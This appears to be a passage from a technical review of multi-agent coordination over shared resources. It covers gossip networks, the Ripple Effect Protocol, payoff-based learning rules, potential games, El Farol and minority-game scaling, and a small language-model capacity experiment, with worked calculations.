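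Rustogi and Singh (1999), in *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision*, studied agents that know the load on only some of the resources. They examined how coordination depends on what each agent knows, how many choices it has and how much of its knowledge others share. They found that two other properties control the process: inertia, which is an agent's tendency to stay with its current choice, and the precision of coordination that the designer demands. Knowledge and choice have regular effects within one range of inertia and precision, but these effects can change or reverse in another. A designer therefore cannot assume that more knowledge will help without knowing how quickly the agents react to it.

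The two roads show why patience and tolerance help. If thirty of the fifty drivers are on the left road and each of them switches with a probability of one sixth, five switch on average, which would leave 25 on each road. The split is exactly even only 19% of the time, but 92% of the time there are between 22 and 28 drivers on the left road. The system settles if the drivers accept any split in that range, but if they insist on an exact balance, they keep switching and disturb a good split.

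In *Self-organising agent communities for autonomic resource management*, Jacyno, Bullock and colleagues (2012) asked how many other agents an agent should know about. Their model has consumers that need a computing service and providers that each offer one type of service at a time. Each consumer keeps a short list of providers, with a score for each. It asks the provider with the highest score first and works down the list until one accepts. An acceptance raises that provider's score and a refusal lowers it. All scores also decay over time, so that old experience counts for less.

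After each attempt to find a service, the consumer exchanges information with the providers on its list, which have learned about other providers from other consumers. Jacyno and colleagues call this gossip. Providers judge which service is in demand from the requests they receive, and they give more weight to requests from consumers that have been refused many times. A provider can switch to a different service, but it then serves nobody for two seconds, four times as long as a normal job.

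In the main test, 120 consumers shared 60 providers that could each serve two requests at once, while demand swung back and forth between two services. The system worked well only when each consumer could remember between about 5 and 11 providers. The results outside this range show two different failures:

- With room for only two providers, consumers lost useful information and split into isolated groups that could not learn from one another.
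- With room for twenty, consumers crowded onto the same popular providers. The refusals that followed led providers to switch services too often, which made good information go out of date even faster.

With unlimited memory, every consumer knew about every provider, and the crowding continued. But lists of twenty did worse than unlimited ones, so performance does not always fall as agents learn more. Jacyno, Bullock and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Service Provisioning and Demand Estimation through Self-Organizing Agent Communities* (2009), that limiting information raised the agents' success by up to 59% compared with making it available to all.

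Short lists work because they keep consumers from all favouring the same providers, so a provider with spare capacity attracts a few new customers instead of all of them. Consumers that need the same service gradually learn about the same group of providers. When demand shifts, a few providers switch services and the rest carry on as before.

Jacyno and colleagues also compared gossip with a central registry. In their test, 600 consumers shared 120 providers that could each handle five requests, so capacity exactly matched the largest possible demand. The registry listed providers by spare capacity and updated every second. Gossiping agents that could each store information on ten providers came close to the best possible throughput. Agents that used the registry did much worse, especially when they all wanted the same service.

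The comparison is evidence against giving every consumer the same ranking, but it shows little about central allocation. The registry only published a list, and every consumer started at the top. The registry did not reserve places, and its information could be a second old, while a job takes half a second. A controller that assigned each consumer to a particular provider would avoid the crowding.

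The range of 5 to 11 also comes from one population, with parameters that Jacyno and colleagues set by trial and error. They did not test whether the best number of peers stays the same or grows when the system has thousands of providers. They also assume that agents report honestly, on the grounds that one firm may own the whole system or at least gain from its efficiency. Rival firms would have less reason to tell customers about each other.

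### Sharing what would change a decision

A trapped agent in the circuit learns that its neighbour removed a resistor, but not that the neighbour would add one if others did. So two agents can keep each other at the minimum even though both would prefer to leave it.

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, designed a way for language-model agents to exchange this missing information. Along with its decision, each agent sends a "sensitivity", a short statement of how the decision would change if conditions did. A company in a supply chain might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Each round has up to four steps:

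1. The agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity, based on its private limits and a small set of working values, such as a target for its stock.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities, by arithmetic or with a language model, and adjusts the agent's working values for the next round.
4. If the whole group has to agree on something, such as a meeting time, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values.

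Chopra and colleagues compared this protocol with agents that sent their decisions and an explanation in ordinary language. The clearest test of local communication was the Beer Game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer form a supply chain. Each sees only its own stock and the orders from the next company. A small change in customer demand tends to grow up the chain because every company overreacts to the orders it receives. When customer demand doubled, agents with the new protocol settled within three or four rounds, while the others took more than ten. The total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251 with sensitivities written in words, and to $4,680 with numerical ones.

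A second test, Fishbanks, is closer to the pasture problem. Twelve fishing companies share a stock of fish that overfishing can destroy. Over eight seasons, the protocol improved a measure of sustainability by 25% and kept the fishery above a critical level for two seasons longer. The stock still declined, so the protocol only delayed the damage. Every company could communicate with every other, so this tests better messages rather than local information.

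The same reservation applies to the largest test, in which agents had to agree on a time and price for seeing a film. The task uses the median of the whole group's values, which an agent that saw only its neighbours could not calculate, so someone has to collect the values from every agent. With 20 agents, between 70% and 75% reached agreement under the protocol, even when many of the links between them were missing, compared with at most 35% without it. Chopra and colleagues report that the protocol still works with up to 200 agents, while the alternative fails beyond 20.

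All three tests used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, with three to five trials per setting. Stronger models may need less help from a protocol, but agents that exchange information can still fail to use it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of language-model agents on tasks that required communication, and found that they gathered partial information but failed to combine it. The best way of communicating also varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 20% of tasks when agents wrote to chosen recipients and 14% when they wrote to everyone, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did best when agents wrote to everyone, at 40%.

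Honesty is the larger obstacle when agents are selfish. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents cooperate and do not lie about their sensitivities. In the fishing test, companies could offer to keep a small fleet if the others did the same, but the protocol could not enforce these offers. A company could make the offer, expecting the others to believe it, and still send out all its boats.

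## Choosing a learning rule that needs only an agent's own results

The circuit's agents did badly in large groups, but Kühnlenz and Nardelli had chosen the agents' decision rule arbitrarily, and a better rule might avoid the solidarity trap. Economists and control engineers have studied what any learning rule can guarantee when agents receive no signal. Some of the guarantees are surprisingly strong, but many take effect too slowly to be useful in a large system.

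### Uncoupled and payoff-based rules

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's next move may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's actions, but not on the other agents' payoffs. For example, a driver can watch the traffic on both roads without knowing how much the other drivers mind being late. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) introduced this condition in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* and remarked that what others do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

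A payoff-based rule uses even less information. The agent knows only which actions it took and what it received each time. The circuit agents' rule is uncoupled but not payoff-based, because the agents also look at what their neighbours did.

### Why smooth adjustment can fail

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when each game has only one equilibrium. Their theorem covers rules that are deterministic, adjust behaviour smoothly in continuous time and depend only on the current state. It also requires the equilibrium to pull agents back firmly after a small disturbance. The theorem assumes nothing about rationality, so the obstacle is the agents' lack of information.

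One of their proofs uses a game with three players who each have two actions. The first player wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. No fixed set of choices satisfies all three, and in the only Nash equilibrium each player chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability.

Now suppose one kind of mismatch becomes worth 10% more to the third player. To keep the third player indifferent between its actions, the first player must choose one of its own actions 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The first player's equilibrium behaviour therefore changes even though its own payoffs stay the same.

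If the first player is at 52.4% and the other two are at 50%, the altered game is in equilibrium, so a rule that finds equilibria must leave the first player where it is. In the original game, the first player should move back to 50%, but its own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule leaves it at 52.4%. The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own error near the original equilibrium.

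The sum of the three rates of self-correction equals the sum of the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If the equilibrium attracted the players, that sum would be negative. Here it is zero, so at least one kind of disturbance grows.

The theorem does not rule out success in narrower families of games, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that an agent that knows the family also knows something about the others' payoffs. Uncoupled rules can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which agents' choices may depend on one another, as when a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to another.

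### What randomness and memory add

A few years later the same economists dropped the requirement that agents behave deterministically. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found that random moves alone are not enough if agents remember only the last step. With a memory of two steps, however, a very simple rule reaches a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in every game that has one:

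- If all agents have just repeated their previous actions, and the agent's own action is its best reply to the others, it plays that action again.
- Otherwise it chooses an action at random.

Once the agents repeat an equilibrium, none of them changes its action again. If every equilibrium involves randomising, agents with longer memories can still reach an approximate equilibrium.

This is a random search, and it can be slow. In the two-road example, the drivers settle only after an even split in which every driver has taken the same road as the day before. Ten drivers choosing at random split evenly on a quarter of days, but all ten repeat their choices only once in 1,024 days. They would need about 4,200 days to settle, and twenty drivers would need about six million.

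An agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot apply this test, because it does not know whether the others repeated their actions and can discover whether another action has a higher payoff only by trying it. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore expect that such agents must keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium. A payoff-based rule can then guarantee only that the group will be in a good state most of the time.

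### A rule with two moods

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a payoff-based rule that leads a group to its highest total payoff. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a small number ε and a number c that exceeds the number of agents. At every step:

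1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries a different one.
2. A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random.
3. A content agent whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks changes nothing.
4. Any other agent takes its latest action and payoff u as its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u) and discontent otherwise.

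The last step makes agents much more likely to settle for a high payoff than for a low one. When all n agents are discontent, the probability that they all settle on a particular outcome is roughly ε^(n − W), where W is their total payoff in that outcome. They are therefore most likely to settle on the outcome with the highest total payoff. All outcomes are about equally hard to leave, because leaving takes one experiment whatever the payoffs. As ε approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time in the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if that outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

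This works only if discontent can spread from one agent to another. Marden and colleagues therefore require the agents to be interdependent, meaning that any group smaller than the whole can change the payoff of at least one agent outside it. Otherwise some agents could stay content with an action that harms everyone else, and nothing the others did would make them search again.

The two roads meet this condition in principle, since a driver who switches changes the travel time on both. But the change is only 80/N minutes, which is 1.6 minutes with fifty drivers and about five seconds with a thousand. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, considers agents that ignore changes below some tolerance, and requires that each group be able to cause a change larger than the tolerance. If drivers ignore changes of up to a minute, the condition holds only for fewer than 80 drivers.

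### Two agents by hand

Suppose two agents share a resource, and each can hold back or add to its use. Marden and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. Each agent gains by adding, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to add.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Chance that two discontent agents both settle on it | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1/2 and 1/2 | ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/2) = ε | 0.001 |
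| One adds, the other holds back | 2/3 and 0 | ε^(1/3) × ε = ε^(4/3) | 0.0001 |
| Both add | 1/3 and 1/3 | ε^(2/3) × ε^(2/3) = ε^(4/3) | 0.0001 |

The middle row covers two outcomes, because either agent can be the one that adds. Mutual restraint is ten times as easy to enter as each of the three alternatives. Any experiment changes both agents' payoffs and usually makes both discontent, so all four outcomes last about equally long. The pair therefore spends roughly 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1), or 77%, of its time in mutual restraint.

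This is slow because the theorem requires c to exceed the number of agents. For two agents with ε at 0.001, a pair that starts with both adding waits at least half a million steps on average for its first experiment. With ε at one in a million, the share of time spent holding back rises to 97%, but the wait grows to at least 500 billion steps. At one step per second, these waits are about six days and 16,000 years. With ten agents and ε at 0.001, each agent would experiment less than once in 10^30 steps.

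The example also shows that an agent following this rule is not selfish. If both agents hold back and one experiments by adding, its payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A selfish agent would keep that gain, but the rule makes the agent discontent 90% of the time, and it goes back to choosing at random. The rule suits machines with one owner, such as the turbines of a wind farm, the application Marden and colleagues have in mind. Households or rival companies would have a reason to replace it.

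### Letting agents keep their gains

Young's own rule is closer to self-interest. A content agent occasionally experiments and adopts the new action only if its payoff rises. If its payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, it waits one step, in a "hopeful" mood after a rise or a "watchful" mood after a fall. If the rise lasts, the agent raises its benchmark. If the fall lasts, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it settles.

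With this rule, a single profitable experiment can move the group out of any state that is not an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no single experiment improves the experimenter's result, and the other agents return to their old mood once the experimenter returns to its old action, so the group leaves only after at least two experiments, made together or in close succession. If agents experiment with a probability of one in a thousand, the group leaves a non-equilibrium state after roughly a thousand steps and an equilibrium after roughly a million. In an interdependent game with a pure Nash equilibrium, a designer can bring the share of time spent at equilibrium as close to 100% as desired by making experiments rarer.

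Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, refined the rule so that agents settle more readily when their payoffs are high. The group then favours the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If no pure equilibrium exists, it favours states that combine a high total payoff with little incentive to deviate.

Finding the equilibrium can be the wrong goal when agents share a resource. At equilibrium, the two agents in the example would both add and receive 1/3 each. The circuit has no finite equilibrium, but if each agent could connect at most 2,000 resistors, the only equilibrium would have every agent at that limit, where utilisation is 18%. A learning rule that found equilibria perfectly would bring the circuit to that state and keep it there.

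### Potential games and log-linear learning

Simpler rules suffice in a potential game, where a quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Selfish moves made one at a time keep raising the potential, so they never lead back to an earlier combination of actions and must end at a pure Nash equilibrium.

The two roads form a potential game. If each road filled up one driver at a time, the travel times that drivers faced on arrival would add up to 2,080 minutes for fifty drivers split thirty to twenty. When one driver moves to the emptier road, this sum falls by 14.4 minutes, exactly the time that driver saves. (Drivers want less time, so the potential is the negative of the sum.) Five such moves bring the sum to its minimum of 2,040 minutes, at an even split. If all thirty drivers on the busier road move at once,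 the sum rises to 3,040 minutes, so the argument holds only when drivers move one at a time.

Log-linear learning adds randomness. One agent at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), so a higher T makes it pick the worse option more often. With T at five minutes, a driver choosing between trips of 68 and 53.6 minutes takes the shorter one 95% of the time, but only 58% of the time when the trips take 60 and 61.6 minutes. In the long run, the group spends time in each state in proportion to e^(potential/T), so a low T keeps it near the highest potential. The basic rule is not payoff-based, because the driver must know how long the other road would have taken.

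Pradelski and Young warn that the potential need not measure the agents' total payoff. In their example, two agents get 40 each if both choose A and 50 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. An agent loses 30 if it alone switches from A to B, but only 20 if it alone switches from B to A, so the potential is higher when both choose A. Log-linear learning favours that outcome, although both agents would get more if they both chose B.

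The circuit has the same defect. If agents judge relative changes in their power, as Kühnlenz and Nardelli's do, it too is a potential game. The potential is

(the sum of log a_i over all agents) − 2 log(a_avg + μ)

The last term is the loss all agents share, and the potential counts it once instead of once per agent. For ten agents, the potential is 35.5 at the shared optimum of 100 resistors each and 60.7 at 2,000 each. Log-linear learning would therefore lead the agents towards overuse.

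### Rewarding an agent's effect on the total

A designer who can choose what the agents maximise can make the potential equal the total. Marden and colleagues, citing work by Wolpert and Tumer, describe a common method, the difference reward, which is the total when the agent is active minus the total when it is inactive. The agent's action cannot affect the amount subtracted, so any change of action that raises its reward raises the total by the same amount.

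In the earlier pasture example, an extra animal raises its owner's payoff by 0.8 but lowers the difference reward by 1, so a herdsman guided by that reward would not add one. On the roads, the first driver to leave the busier side saves 14.4 minutes personally and cuts the total by 28.8, and a difference reward credits the driver with all 28.8.

The difficulty is knowing what the total would be without the agent. On the roads, calculating it requires the number of drivers on each road and the formula for delay. In the circuit, it requires the number of agents, the average number of resistors and the constants of the source. Engineers may be unable to calculate it for a wind farm because they understand too little about how each turbine disturbs the air reaching the others. Marden and colleagues developed the two-mood rule for that situation.

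A designer can program a turbine to maximise its difference reward, but a selfish household responds to its own bill, so a difference reward will influence the household only if someone pays it out in money.

### How long the guarantees take

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents a stronger impossibility result than the one from 2003. It shows that in some games no learning process converges, in a demanding mathematical sense, to Nash equilibrium, even if agents know one another's payoffs. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the proof depends on degenerate games, and that a process that heads straight for a precalculated equilibrium does reach it. It argues that the real obstacle is the amount of computation.

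Uncoupled rules can be slow to reach equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in the worst games with two actions per agent, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents, even to get close to equilibrium. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that even in potential games, a standard family of rules, in which agents favour whatever would have worked best over their whole history, can take exponentially long. Mirror descent, a related method that updates the agent's current strategy instead, can be exponentially faster.

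Selecting the best equilibrium can be even slower. In Pradelski and Young's game with A and B, the odds in favour of B eventually grow as ε^(−0.02), where ε is now the probability of an experiment. Making experiments 10^50 times rarer would therefore improve the odds only tenfold. Pradelski and Young chose the other settings for illustration, but even the most favourable settings their theorem allows would require experiments about 10^8 times rarer for the same improvement. They leave open whether more frequent experiments would find a good state quickly in some classes of games.

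These are worst cases and limits, and many ordinary problems are easier. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies players who all switch to their best replies at once. With two players and many actions, play soon alternated between two states. With three or more players, simulations usually reached an equilibrium quickly. However, these players knew their best replies, while payoff-based learners have to discover them. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) finds that a measure of how close a game is to a potential game predicts how often mirror descent converges. A designer could use such a measure before choosing a rule.

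Even under a fast rule, agents must experiment rarely, and how rarely depends on how many agents there are. If each of ten agents experiments once in a thousand steps, someone is experimenting in about 1% of steps. With a thousand agents, that rises to 63%, and the two experiments close together that can dislodge an equilibrium under Young's rule happen constantly. To get back to 1%, each agent would have to experiment only once in 100,000 steps, so it would take a hundred times as long to try anything new. Meanwhile, demand changes and people connect new devices, so the best state may have changed before the agents find it.

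## Checking whether a result holds for more agents

Designers usually test a system with a few agents and then install it for many. With more agents, each has less influence on the total, so it can learn less about the system from its own results. Random differences between agents average out, which helps, but a tendency to act alike does not, and it is easy to miss in a small test.

### One agent's influence on the total

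In the circuit, Kühnlenz and Nardelli's formula for an agent's gain multiplies the change in total use by 2/N. If every agent is at the shared optimum and one adds a resistor, the rise in total use reduces that agent's power by 0.1% when there are ten agents and by 0.001% when there are a thousand.

The other agents also change their use in the same step. If each of them adds or removes a resistor at random, their combined effect on the agent's power is typically about 0.3% with ten agents and 0.03% with a thousand. This noise is three times as large as the loss the agent needs to detect with ten agents, and 32 times as large with a thousand. To measure the loss to within about half its size, the agent would have to average over about 36 steps with ten agents and 4,000 with a thousand.

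Kühnlenz and Nardelli scale the source with the number of agents, so the differences between their runs with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents come from the system's size alone, not from scarcity. They warn that a designer cannot set the system's variables in advance for a given number of agents and expect a particular behaviour.

The right value for a setting can also depend on the number of agents without the designer noticing. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, all players receive the same feedback, such as "too low by 25". Suppose every player corrects its number by a tenth of the reported error. Ten players then remove the whole error in one round, and five players remove half of it. Twenty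 players overshoot by as much as they were off before, so the sum swings back and forth forever. With thirty players, the error doubles in size every round.

Maini and colleagues found that both people and language models needed more rounds in larger groups. With numerical feedback, and counting unsolved games as 15 rounds, the averages were:

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|
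| 2–3 | 4.3 rounds | 5.0 rounds |
| 4–7 | 8.7 rounds | 8.4 rounds |
| 10–17 | 11.1 rounds | 12.0 rounds |

Some people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players reacting to the error. None of the language-model players did this. The share of people who did rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest. The figures for the largest groups come from only four sessions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

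### Independent and correlated choices

Suppose each agent uses one unit of a resource half the time, so that average demand is N/2. If the agents choose independently, demand typically differs from this average by √N/2 (one standard deviation). That is 5 units with 100 agents, or 10% of average demand, and 50 units with 10,000 agents, or 1%. A designer who wants spare capacity of two standard deviations therefore needs 20% above average demand in the small system but only 2% in the large one.

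Now suppose that any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ. The typical deviation is then larger by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)ρ):

| Correlation between agents | Deviation with 100 agents | Deviation with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 units (10%) | 50 units (1%) |
| 0.001 | 5.2 units (10.5%) | 166 units (3.3%) |
| 0.1 | 17 units (33%) | 1,582 units (32%) |

In a large system with correlated choices, the deviation grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, so its relative size levels off at √ρ, where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.1, this is 32%.

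The middle row is the most dangerous for a tester. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.001 barely changes the result, and a tester would need about 800 rounds to distinguish it from chance. With 10,000 agents, the same correlation more than triples the deviation. If the designer had provided 2% spare capacity, assuming that agents choose independently, the system would overload in about 27% of rounds instead of 2%.

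Real groups often contain several kinds of agents. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) calculates the variance of a mixed group by adding up the correlations of all its pairs. Doubling the size of a bloc of similar agents slightly more than quadruples its number of pairs, so the bloc can dominate the total even if everyone else chooses independently. The paper tests this with 11 language-model agents in the minority game, where the agents on the smaller of two sides win. When all 11 agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, their choices had an average correlation of 0.16. The variance of the difference between the sides, divided by the number of agents, was 2.6, compared with 1 for independent coin flips. If the correlation stayed at 0.16 with 1,001 agents, this figure would be 161.

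The correlation may change, however. It was 0.25 among six agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro when the other five ran a smaller model. Both figures come from only two runs. A designer can use such a calculation to decide whether a large test is worth running, but not as a substitute for the test.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced the El Farol bar problem to study people who cannot deduce the right choice and have to learn from experience. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go to a bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know the attendance in past weeks but cannot consult one another. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect fewer than 60 people, they all go.

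In Arthur's simulation, each person receives a random set of simple forecasting rules and follows whichever has been most accurate so far. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the attendance five weeks ago. For one sample attendance record, these rules predict 35, 49 and 76. A person following either of the first two would go to the bar, and a person following the third would stay home.

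Average attendance always settled at 60. Individuals kept switching rules, but at any time about 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40% predicted more. If too many rules predicted a crowd, few people came, and those rules' accuracy records got worse. The result depends on people having varied rules. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all hundred people would come every week.

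Attendance can average 60 even when the bar is badly used. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all follow the same one, so each week either 0 or 100 people would come. Attendance would still average 60 if everyone came three weeks out of five. Arthur used 100 people throughout, so we can't tell from his experiment how the weekly swings depend on group size.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 language-model agents around a simulated bar with the same 60% threshold. The agents still did not fully solve the problem, and social motives as well as the threshold influenced their choices.

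### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang (1997) simplified the bar problem into the minority game. Agents choose side A or B, and each one on the smaller side wins a point. They learn only which side won, and they remember the last m results. If m = 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible records.

A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record. Each agent receives a few random tables at the start and keeps them throughout. It tracks how many points each table would have won and uses the one with the highest score.

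With 1,001 agents, a split of 500 to 501 produces 500 winners and a split of 1 to 1,000 produces one, so large swings waste the resource. In Challet and Zhang's runs with that many agents, the swings shrank as memory rose from 6 to 8 to 10 rounds. In another run, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst agent with an exact copy of the best one. The population eventually consisted of copies, and the swings became enormous.

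Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, varied both the memory and the number of agents, from 11 to 1,001, with two tables per agent. They found that the variance divided by N depends almost entirely on one control parameter, 2^m/N, which is the number of possible records per agent:

| Value of 2^m/N | Behaviour | Size of the swings |
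|---|---|---|
| Far below 0.5 | Crowded | Much larger than with coin flips |
| About 0.5 | Best coordinated | Smallest, and below the level of coin flips |
| Far above 0.5 | Nearly random | Slightly below the level of coin flips |

Crowding develops because agents learn the same thing from the same record. The first time a record appears, they split roughly evenly between sides A and B. Suppose A wins. Every table that recommended A for this record gains a point, so the next time the record appears, agents prefer a table that recommends A. If each agent has two random tables, about three quarters have at least one such table, so A is badly overcrowded and loses. The tables that recommended B then gain a point, and the scores are level again.

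On those crowded rounds, three quarters of the agents choose side A. That is 25 more than an even split for 100 agents, and 2,500 more for 10,000. If agents chose independently, the typical deviations would be 5 and 50. Adding agents without changing their memory therefore makes the swings grow in proportion to N. Savit and colleagues also found that no agent in the crowded regime won more than half the time. When agents remembered four rounds, the last four results did not help predict the next winner. The last five did, but no agent could remember that many.

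When there are many possible records per agent, the agents' tables have much less in common, so their choices are only loosely linked and the swings grow only as √N. With an intermediate number of records per agent, the choices offset one another enough to make the swings smaller than if each agent flipped a coin, even though every agent is selfish and none communicate.

*Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* calculates that the transition lies at 0.3374 for an infinitely large group. The simulations locate it less precisely because memory must be a whole number of rounds. With 101 agents, the ratio jumps from 0.32 at a memory of five rounds to 0.63 at a memory of six.

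*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains why the transition occurs where the number of agents that still switch tables equals the number of possible records. The agents have to balance the two sides separately for each record to leave no predictable imbalance, and agents that always use the same table cannot help with this. At the transition value of 0.3374, about a third of the agents still switch.

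The control parameter shows why settings do not carry over from a small test. A memory of six rounds gives the best coordination with 101 agents, but leads to crowding in larger groups:

| Agents | 2^m/N with a memory of six | Memory that brings the ratio closest to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.63 | 6 rounds |
| 1,001 | 0.064 | 9 rounds |
| 10,001 | 0.0064 | 12 rounds |

According to *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*, the state with large swings exists below the transition only if the agents start with little preference between their tables. A test that always starts with equal scores could therefore miss a much calmer outcome.

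### True and invented histories

Cavagna (1999), in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, found that the agents needed a common record to coordinate, but that it did not have to be true. Cavagna invented a new random record in every round and showed it to all the agents, while tables still earned points according to which side actually won. With 101 agents, the swings were the same as with the true record, including the better-than-random result near the transition. When each agent saw a different invented record, the group did no better than if everyone had flipped coins.

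Challet and Marsili (2000) later narrowed this claim in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*. They found that the two versions agree only below the transition. Above it, some true records occur more often than others, which reduces the effective number of records. The swings are then smaller with true records than with invented records that are all equally common.

In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues then simulated up to 3,232 agents and found a difference below the transition too. When 2^m/N was less than about 0.2, the true record produced larger swings than invented records did, and the gap widened as the number of agents grew. With the true record, the tables' scores regularly return to a near tie, so agents keep switching between tables. With invented records, the scores drift apart, and more agents stay with one table.

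Ho and colleagues believe that earlier researchers missed the effect because they used only 101 agents, and chance differences between runs hide it in groups of that size. Cavagna's finding described these smaller groups well but failed in groups about thirty times as large.

### Seven small language models and a changing capacity

In the minority game, just under half the agents can win, so the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is always close to one half. Johnson's experiment, published in March 2026, varied this ratio. Seven agents ran small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters and competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each round, an agent received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each recent round, and its model assigned a probability to each possible number for the next round.

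Each agent also had a disposition, p, between 0 and 1. If x is the forecast probability that demand will fit within capacity, the agent tries to use the resource with probability px + (1 − p)(1 − x). An agent with a p of 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with a p of 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents each try with probability C/N.
2. Agents with identical models adjust their dispositions in response to results.
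3. Agents with different models always follow their forecasts.
4. Agents with different models also adjust their dispositions.
5. The agents from level 4 also form groups with others of similar disposition.

When C/N was below about 0.5, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. Above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. The crossover near 0.5 also appeared with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups reduced overloads when the resource was scarce but increased them when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a C/N of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

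Johnson attributes the groups' effect to their size. Seven agents usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. The groups limited how many agents could act together, which reduced the largest surges in demand but also kept demand from rising when capacity was plentiful.

The design fixes several things that a real system would have to discover. The agents do not know the capacity, so outside code uses it to turn their forecasts into a probability of trying. At level 1, the designer sets the probability to C/N, which requires knowing both C and N. Agents form groups because an external rule tracks their loyalty and moves them between groups. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form similar groups without this rule.

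The starting dispositions may also account for much of the crossover. They are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. If the agents make similar forecasts, the average agent therefore starts by trying half the time, whatever the capacity. The following calculation compares seven independent agents that try with probability C/N with seven that simply flip a fair coin:

| Capacity | C/N | Overload rate if each tries with probability C/N | Overload rate if each tries half the time |
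|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The two overload rates cross between capacities of 3 and 4, close to a ratio of 0.5. The same calculation gives a crossover near 0.5 for 11 and 15 agents. Agents that ignore capacity can therefore produce the pattern without intelligence or learning. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's level 5 overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for coin flips. The calculation does not explain level 3, where every agent follows its forecast, or the differences between levels 4 and 5.

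Overload rates are low at high capacities, but units also go unused. Seven agents that try half the time leave an average of 2.5 out of six units unused. Johnson likewise reports that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four when more capacity was available. The experiment's "win rates" have a similar problem, because an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. At a capacity of 1, the most successful agents at level 5 won 84% of the time, but the resource was nearly always overloaded, so they must have won mostly by going without it.

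Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven cars with two charging points, and more sophisticated agents if there are five points. The advice for two points is sound only if someone gives the software the right probability. The advice for five depends on whether idle charging points matter. Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy on AI deployment, argues that groups of about 3 to 15 are realistic for small devices that work without a reliable internet connection. The results give no direct evidence about thousands of agents.

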